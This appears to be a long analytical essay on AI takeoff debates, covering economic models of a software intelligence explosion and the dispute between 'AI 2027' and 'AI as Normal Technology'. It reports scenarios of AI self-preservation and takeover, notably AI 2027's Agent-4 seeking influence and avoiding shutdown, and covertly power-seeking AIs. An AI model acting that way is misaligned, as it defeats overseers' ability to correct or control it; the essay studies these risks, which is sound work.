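Cannell won less of the efficiency argument than he claimed, but even if he had won all of it, he would still call AGI dangerous. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he tells readers they will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive. If AI causes human extinction, he expects it to happen through slow economic competition with machines that don't age and can wait. He also expects power-seeking AIs to act covertly rather than wipe out people who are still useful to the economy.

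A slow process would allow more than one attempt, which should lower the risk somewhat. The size of the reduction depends on whether governments and companies would act on early mistakes, and whether people who had lost their economic value would keep enough influence to make them act. Estimates of energy use per synapse don't help answer either question.

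## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement without more chips

Cannell's calculation about a sudden takeoff leaves one large gap. An AI that learned to do far more with the chips it already had would not have to wait for new ones. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that comes from AI improving its own methods, without a matching rise in chips. For years people argued about it mostly by analogy. Economists have since reduced much of the argument to a few quantities that AI companies could measure, but the companies have published few of the figures.

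### Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Their main subject was how likely AI was to "foom", or improve itself very rapidly. A writer at the economics site Econlib sided with Hanson and thought a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, with no dramatic advantage for whoever built it first. But he was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously. One of his reasons, that observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does, is a premise about how to reason that no fact about computers would refute.

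Yudkowsky moved the argument toward something measurable in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and called this an open problem. Economists are now trying to estimate something similar.

Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve quickly but fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected jumps. To have a test within a few years, both estimated the probability that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said more than 16%. The prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano's prediction, in which he also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest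 problem. His first estimate for gold was below 4%, but he raised it after looking at real problems and medal thresholds.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei also said the company had not used a narrow method built for the task.

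Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but the result is only modest evidence for his view. If we take his figure as 16%, he gave the event twice the probability Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds in favour of his view. Someone who had been 90% confident in Christiano's picture and 10% in Yudkowsky's should now be about 82% confident in Christiano's. The result would have been stronger evidence if one of them had said 70% and the other 20%.

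Neither man appears to have revised his probability of catastrophe because of the result. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano had said in advance that a gold would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. In terms of the invented example of A and B, that would be a large change in the chance of powerful AI, but it would not bear on the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists.

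### Returns to research

The question today supposes that AI systems can do AI research as well as the best people, so that one company could run a great many of them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone could run roughly 20 million, whereas leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. They divide the 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the 5 × 10⁵ that a model uses to do a researcher's day of work, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, co-wrote the paper, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

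Such a workforce would surely speed up research at first. Whether that would then lead to further speed-ups depends on the returns to research effort, usually written r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input quadruples efficiency.

If r is 2 and AI does all the research, one doubling of research input leads to two doublings of efficiency, and the company can then run four times as many AI researchers on the same chips. It needed only twice as many to maintain the old pace, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, doubling the input raises efficiency by a factor of about 1.4, so the company can run only about 1.4 times as many researchers. It needed twice as many to maintain the old pace, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

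Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps at a given moment, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and r is λ ÷ β. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for three values of r, with β set to 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

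| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 10.3 months | 136 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. From the same starting pace, they take less than a year and a half if r is 1.4 and more than eleven years if r is 0.7.

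The estimates of r come mainly from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They counted published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared growth in papers with growth in efficiency. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging over the three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. At that rate, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

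Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from better software and the other half from using more compute. If that is right and the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve about twice as fast to keep AI advancing at its present speed.

The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else limits progress. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.7 in one field. Counting only language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic work more fully might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. Chan and colleagues identify an error in the other direction.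 Compute and algorithms improved together, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms may have needed the extra compute.

Counting researchers also poses a conceptual problem, because most models of the explosion make AI more numerous, while most people who fear one imagine AI getting smarter. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of progress, so that better technology both produces more research per chip and leaves fewer tasks that only humans can do. But nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one exceptional researcher is worth, and r could be much higher or lower depending on the answer.

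### When compute runs short

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, twenty million researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. For instance, researchers can make up for some missing compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more labour can make up for missing compute indefinitely. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping.

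Take a formula that economists often use, with labour and compute weighted equally:

Research effort = (½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Start with one unit of each, so that research effort is 1. Then multiply labour by ten and leave compute alone.

Easy substitution (σ = 2): (½ × 1 + ½ × √10)² ≈ 4.3

Poor substitution (σ = 0.5): 1 ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

Multiplying labour by a thousand multiplies research effort by 266 if labour substitutes easily for chips, and by just under 2 if it substitutes poorly. In the poor case, no amount of labour can more than double research effort.

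Some researchers at Epoch, including Ege Erdil, argue that if labour and compute are complements, software progress can accelerate only until compute becomes a bottleneck. How far it accelerates before then depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If they have equal weights, unlimited labour could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5 and about 30 when σ is 0.83. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers a case where σ is about 0.83. Substitution is still poor at that value, but an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would fit a year's software progress into about twelve days. Two people could therefore agree that compute is a bottleneck and still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

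In the intermediate case, σ = 1, extra labour always helps, but progress also depends on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending at the leading companies, and they use this as its share of research effort. If only labour grows, r must therefore be multiplied by one third, which brings all their estimates below 1, to between 0.4 and 0.6. When they replaced the count of papers with OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers, they estimated r at about 0.96 before this correction and 0.3 after it.

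### An estimate that depends on the specification

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ from data, using wages, headcounts and compute prices for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies bought a lot more compute per researcher, as we would expect if they could easily substitute one for the other. Their estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

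They then assumed instead that tests on small models are a poor guide to what will work on large ones, so researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the best current models. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. Because the best models kept growing, the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

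The two versions give estimates too far apart to average, so the data hardly help anyone choose between an explosion and almost no acceleration. The sample has only 27 observations, and the measure of research compute is crude because Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. If the ratio actually changed, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say the version with large experiments could be badly wrong. Assuming a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of that version's regression, so the 98% of variation it explains is less impressive than it looks.

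The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, which seems generous, since it is on the other side of the threshold they care about. But with equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of over 300 times the original research effort, which is too high to matter much to anyone worried about the next few years.

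Much depends, then, on whether small experiments predict what happens at large scale. Whitfill and Wu argue that more efficient algorithms improve the small runs and the flagship run in proportion, so if an experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the flagship's chips, better software doesn't change the number of experiments a company can run. This answers a possible objection that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so that the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers.

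*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) supports doubts about how much small experiments can reveal. Josephson reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a large advantage at high compute but a fairly small one at low compute. Chan and colleagues reply that people already extrapolate from very small runs and that more research could make them better at it. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. That would be a far better test than another regression on the same four companies, though a convincing version might need as many chips as a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

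### How quickly algorithms are improving

Even the present speed of algorithmic progress is disputed, with published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on this speed, including when AGI will arrive and what happens if companies automate AI research.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ partly because they measure different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects some estimates for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and others for everything developers do to a model. For pretraining, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, while a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues was 3-fold.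 For the whole process, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and Ho's latest, from 2026, is 10-fold. Chan and colleagues rely on December 2025 work by Ho and others, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about 6.3-fold a year.

These differences determine whether r is above 1. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input, counting both people and compute, has roughly tripled every year. Combining that assumption with each estimate gives the following values of r.

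| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Training efficiency, December 2025 | 6.3-fold | 1.68 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The bottom figure, for instance, is ln 10 ÷ ln 3. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different years and research input has not grown at an exactly constant rate. These values also describe people and compute growing together, so they must be lower if compute stays fixed. Still, two people who agree on every equation in the model could reach opposite conclusions because one relies on Gundlach and the other on Ho.

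The difference between small and large models also matters because better algorithms might help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In this extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, a company that automated its research but stopped adding chips would see a burst of progress and then stagnate. They expect such bursts even in less extreme cases, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two steps each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient.

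### The evidence from 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. These are the company's own measurements, and they show how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

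Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the feedback is now. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the extra research effort from a more capable AI, the extra capability from better algorithms, and r. They measure capability on an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. They take r as 1 and estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

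To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point, well below 15%. The fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

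This calculation is useful because readers can see which inputs it depends on. The easiest to dispute is r, and changing it alone can reverse the conclusion. If Ho's tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress is right, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the survey's 9% would already exceed it. With the December 2025 estimate, the threshold is about 9%, almost the same as the figure Anthropic's staff gave for themselves. This doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because the productivity figure is inflated and research input has lately grown faster than the model assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

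Watching the pace of progress may not help much in telling whether AI can speed up its own improvement. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a system can pass the point where improvements amplify one another before anyone sees an acceleration, and it can also progress rapidly without passing that point. In 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth of effective compute would triple its speed by 2029. Experts gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, gave it 8%.

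### What a settled answer would change

This dispute fits the engineering explanation better than any other about AI risk. Both sides name the same quantities and can say which values would prove them wrong. Whitfill has helped produce estimates that favour an explosion and others that count against one. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could release, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in their labs and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts criticisms of the explosion into doubts about growth assumptions, bottlenecks, limits on what self-improvement can achieve, and complaints about how people construct and communicate arguments for catastrophe. Data could settle much of the disagreement over the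 first three.

While the measurements are poor, people have to rely on judgement, so their premises matter. They should matter less as the measurements improve. The standard model was built for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and taken literally it allows infinite progress in a finite time. That gives people who distrust long extrapolations a good reason to doubt this one, though others can point out that r need only stay above 1 for a year or two.

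People who agree about how fast AI will improve might still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, weakening human oversight of AI research, and letting one company or state get far ahead of the rest. They also say that AI might speed up safety research, and that factories, experiments and regulation could slow its effects on the world. Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration might be narrow, with AI improving quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but much more slowly at messier work.

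Two invented people, C and D, put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%, a 200-fold gap. C gives an explosion a 50% chance, and puts catastrophe at 35% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. D gives an explosion only an 8% chance. D's probability of catastrophe given an explosion can be at most 0.1% ÷ 0.08, or 1.25%, because anything higher would push D's overall figure above 0.1%. If both learned that an explosion was coming, C would say 35% and D at most 1.25%, still a gap of at least 28-fold. If both learned that it was not coming, C would say 5% and D at most 0.11%, a gap of at least 45-fold.

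The answer would be different if C feared only a fast takeoff. C might then put the risk at 40% with an intelligence explosion and zero without one, and proof that limited compute prevents such an explosion would lower C's estimate below D's. Some people may reason that way, but Cannell, who rejects the idea of a sudden takeoff, still thinks slow competition with machines could end in extinction.

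The sceptics would also have to say what they expect from twenty million AI systems working as researchers. If training has given those systems goals that conflict with their developers' goals, the developers would have very little time to find out during an explosion. If it hasn't, the same systems could do decades of safety research in a few years. Nobody can work out from r or σ which of these to expect.

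## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two groups published long accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published two weeks later, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with an excellent track record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton whose newsletter used to be called AI Snake Oil. The two sides have since debated several times and written an article together, so there is an unusually good record of where they think they differ.

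### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI systems primarily to help with AI research. It tracks a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks humans alone would need to make the algorithmic progress that the company makes in one week with AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 by September.

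The decisive step comes in March 2027, when OpenBrain's model Agent-3 can do the work of the company's best coder faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because someone has to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

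In AI 2027, AI masters coding first because a computer can check whether code works. Judgement about which experiments to run is harder to train, since feedback is slow and examples are scarce. OpenBrain therefore uses its automated coders to build training exercises in research. In one, a thousand copies of a model share a few hundred chips and score higher for more impressive results. By September the next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

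Agent-4 is also the source of the danger. OpenBrain rewards its models for succeeding at hard tasks but can check their honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 therefore works to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, with no concern for what humans prefer. The authors are very unsure what goals such training would produce and picked one possibility to keep the story concrete.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why the last steps take months. They estimate how long human researchers would need for each step without any increase in training compute, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of each step.

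| Step | Time for humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the best coder to the best AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| From there to far better than any AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| From there to far better than humans at every mental task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

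The geometric mean of a 25-fold and a 250-fold speedup is about 80, so by a rough calculation, 19 years of human work would take about three months. The simulation in AI 2027 gives four months. Altogether, more than a century of human work fits into about thirteen months.

The 80% intervals around these medians are very wide, running from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year step. Even if the automated coder arrives on schedule, superintelligence could therefore arrive anywhere from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Someone who preferred the upper ends of the intervals could accept every step of the model and still expect AI to progress slowly this century.

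The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year, not the middle of their range. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

### From invention to slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of technology, where an invention changes little until people build products around it and reorganise their work to use them. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide this process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters try the products, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models directly raise only the first stage's limit.

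The last stage is the least predictable, because it often requires many people to change together. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also argue that earlier waves of software have already sped up the parts of a job that AI handles well. The remaining delays tend to come from regulation or competition. For instance, if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times faster, they may file more of them.

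The claims so far concern how quickly AI changes the economy, but the dispute with *AI 2027* depends much more on a separate claim about how quickly AI itself improves. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have to deploy systems widely, see how they fail and learn from that before they can build the next ones. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, draws attention to this requirement. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets around it by generating synthetic data, building thousands of training exercises and paying people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Whether that would be enough is an empirical question about training rather than chips.

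Without this claim, slow adoption would offer little protection from the events in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside OpenBrain's own data centres before any customer has used it, so a hospital that takes fifteen years to approve an AI system would not delay the danger.

### Their doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on its definition. They reject the idea that intelligence is a scale on which biology fixes the human position. People can do far more than their ancestors because they have better tools, and AI is one of those tools, so progress in AI often raises human ability too. They also think that many limits on an AI system's power come from what people allow it to control, and that it can't remove those limits by redesigning itself.

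"AI as Normal Technology" argues that few real tasks will resemble chess, where computers far outperform humans. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In forecasting, it argues that a good team with simple software already gets close to the irreducible error, the part of the future that nobody could predict from the available data.

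Alexander replied that evolution on the African savannah never selected for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this almost irrelevant, because they had never based their view of human ability on biology. Alexander did misunderstand them, but his objection can be restated to fit their view, because a team with polls and spreadsheets might also be far from the limit. Forecasting contests can test that if both sides agree on which tools the human team may use. If the team may consult the newest AI, the AI would have to beat people who can copy its answers, so it could hardly ever count as superhuman.

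Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. They think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so someone could agree with them about every limit on how fast AI will change the economy and still think the risk of catastrophe is high.

### What the two sides agree on

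In July 2025, people from both camps met at a workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, but found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted an article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from one side and Narayanan and Kapoor from the other. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The article lists eleven points of agreement. On five, the authors have little to dispute. They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that its spread through the economy is generally good. They also agree that present systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want developers to submit to audits and publish their safety measures, whistleblowers to be protected, and governments to have enough expertise to follow what the companies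 are doing. On the other six points, the authors agree only in part.

| Subject | Shared position | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | A normal technology, which industries adopt gradually | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade | The world would not be normal | How likely this is, and whether a laboratory could build it |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score reveals about real work |
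| Everyday reliability | AI may still fail to book a flight properly at the end of 2029 | Whether a fix takes five to ten years or much longer |
| Alignment | Unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman systems |
| Automated AI research | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause one or run short of real-world data |

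Strong AGI here means systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies developed and deployed such systems within ten years, it would mean the normal technology view "failed and/or is no longer useful". The other three accept that AI is a normal technology until about that point, and they expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with humans still doing most jobs.

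This is close to the earlier test of the two explanations, in which two people suppose that a particular AI system exists and then compare their forecasts. Here the forecasts move closer together, which supports the view that the two sides disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and when. But the condition includes deployment as well as development, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together. If a company's system passed every laboratory test of skill while banks and hospitals had barely begun to use it, Kokotajlo would probably say that strong AGI had arrived. Narayanan might say that it hadn't, and that his view had not been refuted.

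They also agreed only that the world would not be normal, and two people who expect that could still put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 50%. The article contains no such figures, but the row on alignment suggests the gap would be wide. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect controls other than alignment to fail as systems become more superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to help manage the effects of AI. More data on the pace of progress wouldn't settle this part of the dispute.

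### Whether there is a middle ground

Two months before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a middle position between the two accounts is surprisingly hard to find. They describe each account as a worldview, a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another, so combining parts of both can lead to contradictions. They also conclude that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

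Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that these views come as a tight bundle seems too strong for the forecasts with dates. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. Somebody could, without contradiction, take a position between the two and expect AI to automate coding in 2032, AI research in 2045 and most office work in 2060. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that readers can accept their economics without their views on safety, so the bundle can't be as tight as they suggest.

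The claim holds up better for differences about how to reason. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors often ask what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 if AI stays normal, and they count the lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a scenario would be worthless. They say people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. The two sides disagree about how far ahead anyone can forecast, and the record doesn't settle the question. In a 2021 forecast, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Narayanan and Kapoor find his technical predictions there "eerily accurate" but say he got the social effects mostly wrong, which he conceded.

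The two works also treat human choices differently. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* assumes no government or self-imposed slowdown in its estimates, which is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and institutions' decisions are central to it. If governments slowed AI down and strong AGI arrived in 2045, both sides could fairly say that events had not refuted them.

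Some of the apparent disagreement between the two accounts comes from readers who took "normal" to mean minor. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that the name doesn't fit, because Narayanan seemed in an interview to describe company heads handing most of their big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

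### The forecasts after eighteen months

When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November 2025 they had moved those medians two to four years later, which they attributed to events and to improvements in their model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, in large part because it used lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. On that point, the forecasters have moved toward Narayanan and Kapoor for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

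The early parts of the scenario can now be compared with events. For early 2026, AI 2027 described algorithms improving 50% faster because of AI. In the METR survey mentioned earlier, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People tend to overestimate such gains, and faster coding does not make experiments finish sooner, so 50% may be too high. But Anthropic's reports on how much of its research is now done by AI look much like the beginning of OpenBrain's story.

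*AI 2027* relied heavily on METR's measurements of task length to forecast an automated coder. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months from then until the forecast was written. *AI 2027* projected that if the trend continued to speed up, AI would by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. It made a separate allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

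METR's later *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested that month, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. Reaching tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would require seven more doublings, which at 89 days each would take until late 2027. Reaching them by March 2027 would require a doubling about every 52 days, and AI would still succeed half the time instead of 80%.

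That calculation is less certain than it looks. METR regards measurements above 16 hours, where the two sides most need them, as unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos may therefore have been well past that length, and these data can't show whether the trend is still speeding up. Anyone who doubted in 2025 that METR's tasks resemble ordinary work has the same reason to doubt it now.

Benchmark scores have risen as both sides expected. The joint article listed ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that humans can solve completely, among the tests that AI might saturate by 2027 or 2028. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5% at its release in March 2026. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Narayanan and Kapoor had already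 said that such scores would reveal little about jobs, so the result doesn't favor either side much.

### Two readings of adoption

The two sides also disagree about how quickly people have adopted AI so far, even though this can be measured. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project lists slow adoption as the first of six claims that the *AI 2027* side rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor say each side has become more certain of its own reading as more evidence has come out.

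Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is that people confuse access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which is often cited as proof of unprecedented speed. By their account, it then took about a year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day. Most American doctors now use some AI, but much of that use is for routine tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. A critic's 2026 post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes similar figures from the original essay, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

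These numbers support the claim that adoption was shallow in 2024 and early 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2026 because the systems have changed a lot since then. The figure for reasoning models also shows how quickly a product decision can change behaviour. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing automatically whether to reason at length, without users having to learn anything.

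Anthropic's figures for its own research suggest that AI companies are adopting the technology much faster. Those figures measure something different from doctors' use of chatbots, but the contrast makes sense because an AI company builds the tool, understands its faults and can test much of the output automatically, while a doctor faces malpractice suits and a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about medicine but wrong about AI research, the only field where adoption has to be fast for the events in *AI 2027* to begin.

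### What would change their minds

Many readers became more sympathetic to "AI as Normal Technology" after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their argument never depended on AI capabilities ceasing to improve. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them. Their position is consistent, but it also means that most AI news has no bearing on their view.

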